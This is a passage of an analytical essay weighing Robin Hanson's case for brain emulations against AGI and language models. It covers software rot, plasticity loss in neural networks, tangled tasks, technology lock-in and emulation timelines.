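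The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the new code had been much worse. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91 to 85 percent.

These measures cover only the first part of a program's life. A booking system can work after its tenth special case and still be very hard to change the following year. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure maintainability and so can't rule out a loss of quality. The share of changes that received written review comments from a person had also fallen from about 39 to 21 percent, so some problems may have gone unnoticed. The study is evidence against any claim that AI-written code deteriorates within weeks, but Hanson's prediction is about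 longer periods.

He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues that tested maintainability more directly. Developers extended programs that others had written with AI help, and Borg and colleagues found no loss of maintainability. Hanson's theory wouldn't lead anyone to expect this result, although people had helped write the code.

The company's results fit his division of tasks better than his prediction about decay. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was only 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this difference if artificial code does better on new work than on old systems with many accumulated dependencies. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. The models released during the study, up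 to Opus 4.6, are now outdated, and newer ones may handle old code better.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, and suggests that the agents' requests may have been narrower. That would also fit Hanson's division, with people giving AI the small jobs. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes were larger than other changes, and the growth was mostly in new features and bug fixes.

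### When rewriting is cheap

Even if AI-written code rots faster, it may not matter much. Hanson's case for brain code on lasting tasks assumes that rewriting software is expensive. If an AGI could rewrite the software in the earlier example for $1,000 instead of $100,000, its owner would still pay $100,000 for the first version but could then have it rewritten before each of the ten small changes. The total would be $160,000, compared with $250,000 for the em. The software would rot as fast as before, but the owner would replace it before the rot mattered.

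Rewriting a program from scratch works only if somebody knows everything the old one did. A compiler can start again because the source code specifies what to produce, but few organizations have a complete description of their software. A restaurant's booking program may have a rule, added years ago and never written down, that keeps the table by the kitchen free on Fridays. An AGI could recover the rule from the old code, but it might not be able to tell whether the restaurant still needs it. An em that had worked there for years might know, and so might an AGI that had kept good records.

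## Where trained neural networks fit

Hanson's theory contrasts code that evolution produced with code that people type. An AGI would probably consist of neither. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* mentions only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. Large language models are now the leading candidates for AGI, and almost everything they can do comes from that kind of analysis.

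People write the program that runs a language model, but it is short. It arranges simple units in layers and specifies how each layer passes numbers to the next. The model's abilities lie in its weights, or parameters, which start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can translate, summarize and write programs, although nobody gave it a procedure for any of these tasks.

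### Brains, programs and models compared

Most of the entries below for brains and hand-written programs come from Hanson's essay. The last column is not his.

| Property | Brains | Hand-written programs | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution, then a lifetime of learning | People write and edit them | Training sets the weights in a layout people chose |
| Connections | Dense | Few, to limit dependencies | Dense |
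| Local damage | Often tolerable | Often fatal | Often tolerable |
| Memory and processing | Together | Separate | Together in the weights |
| Finding stored information | By content | By address | Mostly by content |
| Order of work | Parallel within each step of thought | Mostly one operation at a time | Parallel within each token |
| Hardware and software | Inseparable | Separate | Separate |
| Learning and doing | Together | Separate | Mostly separate |
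| Room for new abilities | Very tight | Ample | Fixed when training starts |
| Effect of long change | Learned parts stiffen slowly, inherited parts hardly at all | They rot, and people rewrite them | Disputed |

Hanson observes that people do their most general thinking step by step, and that at each step the whole brain adds up many small contributions. A language model works in a surprisingly similar sequence. It adds up many contributions to choose one token, appends that token to the text and starts again.

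Two of the rows where models resemble programs matter a lot for cost. A model's software is separate from its hardware, so anyone can copy it, though the same would be true of an em. Learning is also mostly separate from doing, so many users can share one set of weights, as in the memo example.

A language model is artificial code by origin, because people built it, but its structure is mostly like a brain's. Hanson's predictions about who gets which tasks depend on structure, so his predictions for emulations fit a language model better than his predictions for artificial code.

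### Whether training also produces integration

Hanson thinks brains are well integrated because evolution searched for a very long time with very little room. Training is also a search with limited room. The model in the memo example has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, so it takes up one terabyte. If its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, the text takes up 80 terabytes. The model is too small to store all of that text, so training favours representations that serve many passages at once. This is much the same pressure Hanson describes in brains. If it has the same effect, ems lose their advantage in integration and are still more expensive to run.

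Hanson had an answer to this before language models became important. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* calls brain software a marvel of integration and abstraction, and suggests that for a long time artificial software could match it only with unrealistically large investments. Training this model would take about 6×10^24 operations, using the common approximation of six operations per token for each weight in use. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing, six people's brains together perform about that many in their first 30 years. Evolution used far more. But the feedback in evolution was mostly which whole organisms left descendants, while each step of training calculates which way to move each weight. Counting operations therefore exaggerates evolution's advantage, and nobody knows by how much.

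In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that some of the same internal features were active in all three languages, which is abstraction in Hanson's sense. The model shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

It less clearly shows integration. Finding an antonym is a small task, whereas a company director has to notice that a remark in one meeting changes the meaning of a report from another. The researchers also said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rest could involve a lot of shared machinery or a lot of separate tricks.

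The effect of size doesn't fit Hanson's mechanism well either. If lack of room forces a system to share its parts, smaller models should share more, but the larger model did. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found something similar in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, which tested how quickly models could learn Vietnamese after training on eight unrelated or distantly related languages. More training on those languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. The benefit reached 0.5 percent for a model with 53 million weights and more than 1.5 percent for one with 314 million.

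Networks also do not always use all their capacity. After long training, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model were nearly inactive. The measurement used Vietnamese text, so some of those units may have been active for other languages, but the model does not seem short of capacity.

So the objection is fairly strong on abstraction but unproven on integration. If models can share their parts without being short of space, limited room in the skull may not be what made brains well organized, which would weaken Hanson's reason for expecting ems to keep their lead.

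### What Hanson has said about language models

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was still current, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He guessed that emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach that level first. He wrote that impressive AI demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that those of 1983 had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research far too early. He also noted that far more money went to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI.

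The pay comparison is a sensible check on hype, but it can't be used to assess ems, because they earn nothing. Models have also improved enormously since GPT-3, and his offer to bet that human-level AI was at least thirty years away looks much riskier now.

Hanson discussed the subject at more length in *Is AGI Far?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It covers comparisons of ems with language models and of human brains with legacy software, as well as rot in software and brains. Legacy software is old software that an organization still depends on and finds hard to replace, so the comparison fits his view of brain code as valuable, tangled and hard to edit.

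He still favoured ems as a subject about ten years after his book. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says they are not obviously the first kind of human-level AI, but have a "substantial chance" of being so. He finds them easier to forecast because we know so much about people, whereas language models could still develop in a vast number of ways. Ease of forecasting is a good reason to write a book about ems, but not to expect them to win. The wide range of possible rivals probably makes it more likely that one of them is better than ems.

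He has kept to his general position on rot. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he extends it to firms, noting that half the companies in the S&P 500 weren't in it 20 years earlier. In his view, society stays healthy because it keeps replacing them. AI developers already replace models in much the same way, training new ones and retiring old ones. If the analogy holds, every model could rot without the supply of good models getting worse.

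### The case that networks don't rot

Years earlier, a commenter on Hanson's exchange with Lemire about software rot had argued the opposite. The commenter said that programs rot partly because most small changes break them, so the versions between two working ones usually don't run. A neural network changes smoothly, so a version halfway between two good ones often works too, and training can move toward a new task in small steps. Because tasks have a lot in common, a network that has learned one should find the next easier, so it would make more sense to keep adapting an old network than to start again. The commenter thought human brains supported this, since people keep improving for decades and decline only when all their other cells do.

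Hanson's side replied that networks still have some architecture and that nobody had yet tried them on systems as complex as large programs. People are the best learners we know of, but the systems they build still rot.

Both sides were partly right. Hanson defines rot as a system becoming more fragile and harder to change, and neural networks have a version of both problems.

The fragility is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. Both sets relied on the same weights, so changing the weights for one damaged the other. A program with a separate procedure for each set wouldn't have this problem. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, if they still have them.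 An adult who learns French doesn't usually forget English, so brains must have some better solution, and a faithful em would have it too, even if nobody understood it.

Loss of plasticity means that a network gets worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. In experiments based on images of handwritten digits, Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that it tends to appear after long training on changing data, and earlier in small networks. Such experiments did not show whether it affects language models trained on ordinary text.

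Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this with models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

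All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. From the whole set, the researchers estimated when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size postpones the decline by about 77 percent, so larger models help, but with diminishing returns. For 1 billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 result by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of about that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw no consistent decline in such models after 2 trillion.

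To test whether the abrupt switches between languages caused the decline, the researchers trained three of the smaller models on a steady mixture of all eight languages. Those models declined too. One with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion with the switches.

The effect is real but small, and the test differs from most jobs because a clerk has to learn a new rule from one correction, not from 5 billion tokens of practice. For a model with 1 trillion weights, the formula predicts that decline would start at about 540 trillion tokens. That is a guess, since the model would be more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

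If the guess is anywhere near right, loss of plasticity would hardly matter to a large model that learned only one job. Suppose a worker reads, hears and writes 50,000 tokens a day. A model learning that job would take almost 30 million years to get through 540 trillion tokens. Sharing a model makes it cheaper, but one that learned from a million workers at once would get through that many tokens in 30 years, and the 1-billion-weight model would reach its limit in 36 days.

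Nobody knows exactly what causes loss of plasticity. Inactive units, growing weights and attention spread too evenly or concentrated too narrowly all tended to accompany it, but none was associated with it in every model. Developers can still try remedies such as Continual Backpropagation, a method from Dohare and colleagues that resets inactive units. Han and colleagues (2026) found that pulling weights more strongly toward zero keeps a model more adaptable, though it learns its original material less well. Cho and colleagues (2026) proposed a method to counter both forgetting and loss of plasticity. They tested it on models with more than a billion weights, but on only eight tasks, which may be too few for plasticity to decline.

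An em's owner has fewer options. Resetting the em's least active neurons might erase something it needs, and going back to a younger saved copy loses everything the em has learned since.

### Retraining a model or letting an em learn

An em learns while it works, so its employer doesn't pay extra for training but does lose some output to mistakes and slow days. A model's owner has to decide when to retrain it. Training the imaginary model from scratch takes 4.2 million chip-hours if the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, which costs $8.3 million at the same assumed $2 per chip-hour. Staff, data and failed experiments could make the total several times higher.

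Suppose an em needs 300 hours to learn a new job. Under the assumptions that favour the em, and at ten times human speed, learning the job costs $75,000. An employer would never train a new model to fill one such job, but a supplier filling more than about 110 such jobs could train one for less per job. If the em instead needs Schons's 20,000 chips and runs at human speed, learning the job costs $12 million, which is more than training the model.

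Few suppliers would train a model from scratch for this, because they could fine-tune the existing one, which means training it a little further. If the job produced 100 million tokens of useful examples, fine-tuning would take about 21 chip-hours and cost $42, so computing isn't the obstacle. But an apprentice who took in 50,000 tokens a day would encounter fewer than 2 million in 300 hours, and many of the lessons would come from a supervisor's expression or a late delivery. Someone would have to turn those lessons into examples for the model, then check that fine-tuning hadn't made it forget anything else.

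A cheaper substitute is to let the model keep notes. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* describes agents on social media that make plans and remember people by writing things down, like the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories, though they sometimes fail to do so. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of email, but less well for skills, such as playing the violin. The agent also has to know when to check its notes, as an em does with its searchable records.

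Ems are therefore most likely to win jobs that require many lessons that are hard to write down and useful in only one place. A supplier can afford to train a model properly on a lesson that thousands of employers need. An AGI that could update its own weights from a few examples without forgetting what it already knew would win even the jobs that depend on local lessons, though it would lose some of the savings from sharing the same weights among employers.

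### What a model inherits from human text

Hanson would say that such an AGI is also our descendant. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines genes as whatever codes for the behaviour of people and their descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture. Developers give AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. He told Info-Tech that he means "descendant" literally, because in Darwinian theory a descendant is something that comes from you and shares features with you because you caused it to have them.

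By that definition a language model qualifies easily, and so would any AGI trained on human writing. But if both kinds of mind count as descendants of brain code, then brain code wins whichever one gets the work, and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. It is more useful to ask what was passed on and how.

An em copies the mechanism that produces one person's behaviour. A language model is more like the model trained on a diary, but its training text comes from millions of people. It covers more languages and more law than any of them, but it lacks whatever they didn't write down, such as the reason for keeping the table by the kitchen free on Fridays. It also has no childhood or career of its own.

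Underwood, a literary scholar, sees language models as another step in moving culture outside our heads, after language and writing. If he is right, the long-standing fit between brain code and human institutions gives ems less of an advantage than Hanson expects. Hanson told Info-Tech that inventions such as language, law and trade will last indefinitely, but people have written about all of them at length. A model trained on that writing starts with much of the same fit, and it can use many tools made for people because its training text includes the instructions.

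Inheriting one culture could be a weakness too. In the same interview, Hanson worries that AIs will all inherit our present world culture, leaving too little variety for selection to correct mistakes while the world changes even faster. Ems scanned from many kinds of people might bring more variety than a few models trained on much the same text. But employers would have to choose a varied group of ems, and they probably won't if copies of the best contract lawyer can fill the whole profession.

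## Existing tools, standards and platform lock-in

The advantage brain code gets from its long fit with human institutions depends on how much else has to change when a different kind of mind takes over a job. Hanson discusses this most fully in *A Tangled Task Future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He defines a tangled task as one that needs close coordination with many other interdependent tasks or with a complicated part of the physical world. For example, a farmer who works alone has a tangled task if the right harvest day depends on many details of the soil, weather and crop.

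### Tangled tasks

Hanson thinks the kinds of work that are more tangled on average include judging quality, checking compliance with rules, planning, thinking creatively, selling, resolving conflicts, training, advising and managing. His less tangled kinds include monitoring, estimating, moving objects, operating machines, using computers, drafting technical designs and repairing equipment. People who do tangled tasks tend to earn more, particularly in large organizations.

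Coordinating interdependent work can take a lot of time. Langlois (2023) recounts in *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules* that when IBM wrote the operating system for its 360 computers in the 1960s, the project's manager wanted every programmer to see every detail of the system. Within six months the project's workbook was about five feet thick, and each programmer had to file about 150 pages of changes a day.

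Firms reduce the effort of coordination by grouping connected tasks. Coordination is easiest within one person's head, harder between colleagues, and harder still between divisions or countries. An AGI that can do a whole department's work could avoid much of this effort, because most of the department's connections would become internal to it and only its dealings with outsiders would have to suit anyone else.

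Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, where it makes sense to start with the loosest. Programmers began with simple, isolated tasks and moved on to more tangled ones as hardware got cheaper. Language models don't fit this order well. They write, interpret, advise and plan, all of which he lists among the more tangled tasks, while machines still struggle to repair equipment in unfamiliar places.

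Hanson could reply that people give models only the less tangled part of such work. Advice about a tax form takes one conversation, but an adviser to a family firm has to remember what family members said about each other last year. This is plausible, but it means his list of task types is a poor guide to which jobs AI will take next.

### Human minds as a legacy system

Many large systems stay in use because so many other systems depend on them that redesigning them from scratch isn't worthwhile. Hanson suggests that human minds could be one of these, since people have fitted language, contract law, firms and tools to human brains over a very long time. The descendants of brain code may keep the brain's main networks for attention and reflection and add new modules to them. They may also talk in a descendant of natural language and make agreements under a descendant of contract law. Hanson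 doesn't claim to know what will be most competitive in the very distant future, but he thinks brain code has a chance.

In an invented example, a hospital pays a purchasing officer $80,000 a year. She takes requests from nurses in the corridor, haggles with suppliers by phone and explains odd invoices to the auditor. A program could do the purchasing for $20,000 a year, but it accepts only forms, so the hospital would have to change how eight other people work, at a cost of $20,000 per person. The hospital would spend $160,000 to save $60,000 a year, and would need two years and eight months to recover the money.

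If an em of the officer cost $25,000 a year and needed none of these changes, the program would still be $5,000 a year cheaper, but the hospital would need 32 years to recover the cost of switching to it. That switching cost is the coordination term in the earlier cost rule, and here it outweighs a 20 percent difference in running costs.

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016 as much as possible. She should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because later programmers will then build on her design choices. If they move to frameworks from firms like Apple and Google, they will redesign more from scratch. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope for the opposite, since she can join a new framework early and shape it. Someone who only wants good software would want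 people to replace frameworks neither too quickly nor too slowly.

Human minds are the old framework in this comparison, and Microsoft's history is only partly encouraging for them. Windows still ran most personal computers in 2016, but most phones ran software from Google or Apple, so an incumbent can keep its existing market and still miss most of the growth.

### How a technology gets locked in

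W. Brian Arthur published economists' standard model of this kind of persistence in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, each new user makes a technology more useful to later ones, for example because engineers improve it as it spreads. People choose between technologies A and B one at a time and never switch. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and an observer can't tell which kind of person will choose next.

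For a person who prefers B, the two technologies are worth:

value of A = a + s·nA

value of B = b + s·nB

Here a and b are what each technology would be worth with no other users, nA and nB are the numbers of existing users, and s is the benefit from each existing user. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the condition under which this person chooses A anyway:

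nA − nB > (b − a)/s

Suppose B's own advantage is 10 for people who prefer it, and each existing user adds 0.1 to an option's value. The threshold is then a lead of 10/0.1, or 100 users. Once A leads by 101, its extra users are worth 10.1, so even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A. From then on everybody chooses A, and each choice adds to its lead.

If the people who prefer A feel equally strongly, B can win in the same way. If A and B start level, each has an even chance, and on average about 10,000 people choose before one wins. An early lead of 50 raises A's chance to roughly 75 percent. Once A has won, a small subsidy for B makes no difference. At a lead of 300, someone who prefers B is still better off by 20 with A, and that advantage grows with every new user.

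Lock-in depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits level off. He also described two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, that shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, so mills with different cotton supplies chose different machines.

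Arthur modelled competition between two new technologies, whereas Hanson has an established one in mind. But Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits them, adapt other equipment to it, and then find that conditions have changed. His examples included the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Human minds would fit this description well if ems and AGIs both became available while the economy still ran on human labour.

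Arthur's lock-in model suits minds less well in one respect, because minds can be copied. The users in it arrive one at a time and can't bring others with them. But a single company could rent 100,000 copies of an AGI and give them their own tools and standards, which would then start with a large group of users. The company could do the same with ems.

### Do bad standards really last?

Economists disagree about whether markets get stuck with much worse technologies, and a lot of the argument has been about typewriter keyboards. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used QWERTY as an example of an inferior standard that had prevailed through historical accident. QWERTY is usually compared with the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. The story spread well beyond economics. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) cites a Newsweek article in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak compared Apple's operating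 system to the Dvorak keyboard, as a better product that had lost.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. Three of the ergonomic studies they cited found Dvorak faster, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, but they didn't consider this a clear advantage.

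Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was not an accident. On early typewriters, each letter sat on a metal bar, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck one right after the other. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would strike neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

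QWERTY was therefore an excellent layout for its first machines. Computers have no typebars to jam, so its original advantage can't explain why people still use it. Galbraith and Kay suggest reasons other than lock-in, but QWERTY has outlasted the problem it solved, and in that it looks a lot like Arthur's narrow-gauge railways.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), David objected that his critics Liebowitz and Margolis counted lock-in as serious only if people could gain by switching even after paying every cost of arranging the switch. Rational people wouldn't stay in that position for long, so the definition makes serious lock-in nearly impossible. David uses "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system can leave only after some outside change. People may all prefer a different standard but keep the current one, because nobody wants to switch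 alone and organizing a joint switch is expensive.

He also argued that people hide the cost of old choices by patching them. Before the year 2000, programmers spent heavily on repairing software that might have failed when the date changed. Other programs and data formats might have been trivial to modify, but people hadn't installed those. The repairs counted as productive investment, although part of the money went on undoing an earlier mistake.

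David's point about the definition is good, but it doesn't provide examples of large losses. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who concluded that such cases were scarce both in real markets and in the laboratory. The evidence for lock-in is better when the rival is only slightly superior. Typists, for example, might reasonably refuse to retrain for a 5 percent gain.

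Lock-in can help ems only to a limited extent. The earlier estimates for writing a memo ranged from roughly equal costs for the two minds to an em costing more than a million times as much. An installed base might decide the contest when the costs are close, but it can't keep an em in a job when the em costs a thousand times more than the alternative, unless the job is extraordinarily tangled or the law protects it.

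### Newcomers that use the old interfaces

Arthur's threshold assumes that a person who chooses B gets no benefit from A's users. If each technology works with everything made for the other, every user helps both equally, so a person who prefers B will choose it however far ahead A is.

Partial compatibility also helps. Suppose each user of one technology gives users of the other 90 percent of the usual benefit. A lead then counts for a tenth as much, so A needs to be more than 1,000 users ahead before people who prefer B choose A instead. A converter that made the two fully compatible, at a price equivalent to 4, would cut B's advantage from 10 to 6, but no lead by A could remove what is left.

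Electricity has worked this way. Alternating current beat direct current in the nineteenth century, and grids still supply it. But computers, phones, LED lights and electric vehicles run on direct current, and CleanTechnica (2025) notes that every phone charger is a small converter. Converters let direct current power most devices without anyone replacing the grid, and they removed much of the reason to replace it.

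Something similar could happen with minds. If AGIs can use human language and human software, employers can hire them without rebuilding anything, and have less reason to abandon that language and software. Much of the legacy Hanson describes would then survive without protecting human minds from competition. In the hospital example, an AGI that can answer the nurses, phone the suppliers and write to the auditor makes the $160,000 of changes unnecessary. Because it costs $20,000 a year and the em costs $25,000, it takes the em's job immediately.

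AI agents can already do some of this. The coding agents in the earlier experiments edited ordinary files and ran commands that people had designed for other people. RAND, an American policy research organization, used language models to draft most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. It has the usual summary, chapters and footnotes, so policymakers can read it like any other report.

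Human jobs are also easier for an AGI to take over than the legacy argument suggests, because employers have always had to replace workers who resign, fall ill or die. They write job descriptions, keep shared files and use standard contracts so that a stranger can take over. These resemble the common interfaces that Langlois describes, which let the owner of a system replace one part without redesigning the others. They don't capture everything a good worker knows, but an employer who can replace one person with another has already done some of the preparation for using an AGI instead.

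### New standards and cheaper rewriting

Developers have begun to make standards for AI agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to give models a uniform way to connect to outside tools and data. In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different suppliers exchange messages. If these standards or their successors spread, the tools already built on them could favour AGI.

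Existing standards so far favour artificial general intelligence only slightly over brain emulations (ems). A tool offered through the Model Context Protocol normally comes with a description in ordinary language, which an em could read too. Standards would be a more serious obstacle for ems if AI agents started exchanging the internal numbers of their networks, because an em, like any human mind, could not follow those without a translator.

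Old software may also be getting easier to leave. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, reported porting 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. Sumner's figures come to nearly 49,000 lines a day, which is possible only if machines do almost all the writing. If other programmers could do the same, the effort of rewriting old code would no longer be much of a reason to keep it.

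This example calls for caution, partly because the report is Sumner's own and Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in 2025. A port also has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should behave like the old one and programmers can run the same tests on both. Hanson remarks that evolution left us no test suite for the brain, and few companies have one for their own habits. A port can also change the inside of a program without requiring its users to do anything differently, so this one shows that code is becoming cheaper to replace, but not that people's habits and agreements are.

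### Where old systems hold on

AI can't replace some parts of an installed base by editing files, however fast it works. Widening a railway, for example, requires rebuilding tunnels and platforms. Even when converters are cheap, some users keep the old standard. New York's utility still supplied direct current to a few customers in 2007, more than a century after alternating current became the standard.

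Other systems last because nobody fully understands them. Langlois describes how Intel had builders copy a successful factory exactly, down to the colour of the bathrooms, when it expanded chip production in the 1980s. Intel knew it couldn't trace all the ways the parts of a factory affected one another. In the 1990s, car makers tried buying large ready-made sections from suppliers, but went back to doing more of the assembly themselves to keep control of quality and know-how.

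Emulation would let an employer apply Intel's method to people. If a team works well and nobody knows why, the employer could scan all the members and copy the whole team. Replacing one member with an AGI would require discovering which of that person's habits had mattered. This advantage for ems is limited to teams of people who still exist when scanning becomes possible. It is also greatest in stable conditions, which are unlikely in an economy with millions of copied minds. Langlois argues that tightly connected systems can outperform modular ones in a stable environment, but that modular systems are much better at producing change.

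Legal requirements may be the longest-lasting form of lock-in. If the law allows only a licensed person to sign a prescription, an AGI can't take over that task however little it costs. In *Understanding Carbon lock-in*, Unruh uses cars and electricity generation to show how technologies and institutions can keep each other in place. He considers this lock-in persistent but not permanent.

Such a law might not admit ems, though. Ems would fit some legal institutions well because they could understand a promise and fear a penalty. But most of them would be copies, which the law has never had to deal with. Contract law assumes that each person exists once, so courts would have to decide whether a copy can use its original's medical licence and whether it owes its original's debts.

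### Who would be the incumbent?

The legacy argument favors ems only if tools and standards still suit human minds when the first ems arrive. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, reported that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish might take three to eight years and that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. As of late 2026, researchers have basic models of nearly all the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons. A mouse has 70 million neurons, and models of its brain cover only certain regions, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the part that handles vision.

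Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish work, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The price per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 8,600 to bring the total down to $1 billion.

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as more fundamental than any shortage of computing. Researchers have to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, but they can map its wiring only after the animal is dead, because mapping requires cutting the brain into very thin slices. Very few datasets contain both for the same individual. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, to around a million cells at once in the mouse cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain far behind mapping. Builders of a human em would therefore have to infer what most cells do from their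 structure and chemistry, which is still an unsolved problem.

AI is much further along than brain emulation, since people already pay for its work. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect it within one to four years. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

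These forecasts have a weak track record because the predicted dates have passed for only a few of them. The median answer in the same survey was 2116 for the full automation of labour, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, most of the estimates put AGI well ahead of human emulation. For ems to come first, progress in AI would have to stall for a long time or progress in emulation would have to speed up enormously.

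### If ems come first

In the Overcoming Bias essay about the Microsoft engineer, Hanson describes a future in which ems arrive while people still hold most jobs. Ems cost less than the people they replace, so designers of new systems use more human-like labour and less ordinary software than they otherwise would. Communication, trade, law and war stay fitted to human minds for longer, which Hanson measures in doublings of the economy because a great deal could change in a few calendar years. Ems also become better at taking brain code apart, so later software borrows more from it.

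The legacy argument works best when ems arrive before AGI, but an early start doesn't guarantee lasting influence. One commenter asked what horses had contributed to transport that would not have existed if people had gone straight from walking to cars. Someone replied that horses need much the same things as people, so nobody had changed much to accommodate them. Cars could also use roads that had served horses for centuries. In the same way, an AGI that arrived later could use the offices, contracts and software that ems had maintained.

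Hanson also predicts, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* on Overcoming Bias, that ems would take back many of the mental tasks that people had recently lost to computers. These invented prices for doing each task once illustrate why.

| Task | Person | Ordinary software | Em | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a batch of invoices | $100 | $5 | $40 | $1 |
| Handling a set of complaints | $100 | $60 | $40 | $3 |
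| Negotiating a lease | $100 | $120 | $40 | $10 |

Before ems or AGI exist, software sorts the invoices and handles the complaints, and a person negotiates the lease. When ems become available at $40, they take over the complaints and the lease, while software still sorts the invoices. The prediction makes sense because software's only advantage in handling complaints was that it was cheaper than a person, and an em does the same work as the person for less than half the price.

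If the AGI in the last column is already available, it undercuts the ems on all three tasks, and the ems get none of the work. The prediction holds only for tasks that the AGI does for more than $40 or can't do at all.

### If AGI comes first

An early AGI would enter an economy made for people, and would probably use human language and software in its first jobs. As it took over neighbouring tasks, its owners would have less reason to keep the parts of the old system that existed only for human workers. For example, an AGI that handled purchasing would write to a human auditor in English, but could exchange records directly with an AGI auditor.

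When ems finally arrived, they would be at a disadvantage, because an employer who replaced one AGI with an em would have to change the tasks around it. The hospital would have had to do the same for the program that accepted only forms. Hanson acknowledges a similar problem for the influence of brain code. By the time engineers understand the brain well, they may have invested so much in other approaches that borrowing from the brain isn't worth it.

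The effect of the delay depends on its length and on how fast the economy grows. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's growth model, the economy would double 20 times in 30 years and be about a million times larger when ems arrived. Almost none of its tools would have been built for human minds alone. Even after a 15-year delay, the economy would be about a thousand times larger. At the older rate of one doubling every 16 years, it would not quite quadruple in 30 years, and much of today's installed base might still be in use.

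### If AGI builds ems

AGI could also shorten the delay. AI already helps researchers trace neurons in brain images, which is one reason the price has fallen. An AGI might do the remaining proofreading, design better probes and fit the cell models, though it would still have to wait for people or robots to prepare tissue and record from living brains. But if it cut the delay from 30 years to three, the economy would double only twice in the meantime, and many human tools and institutions would remain.

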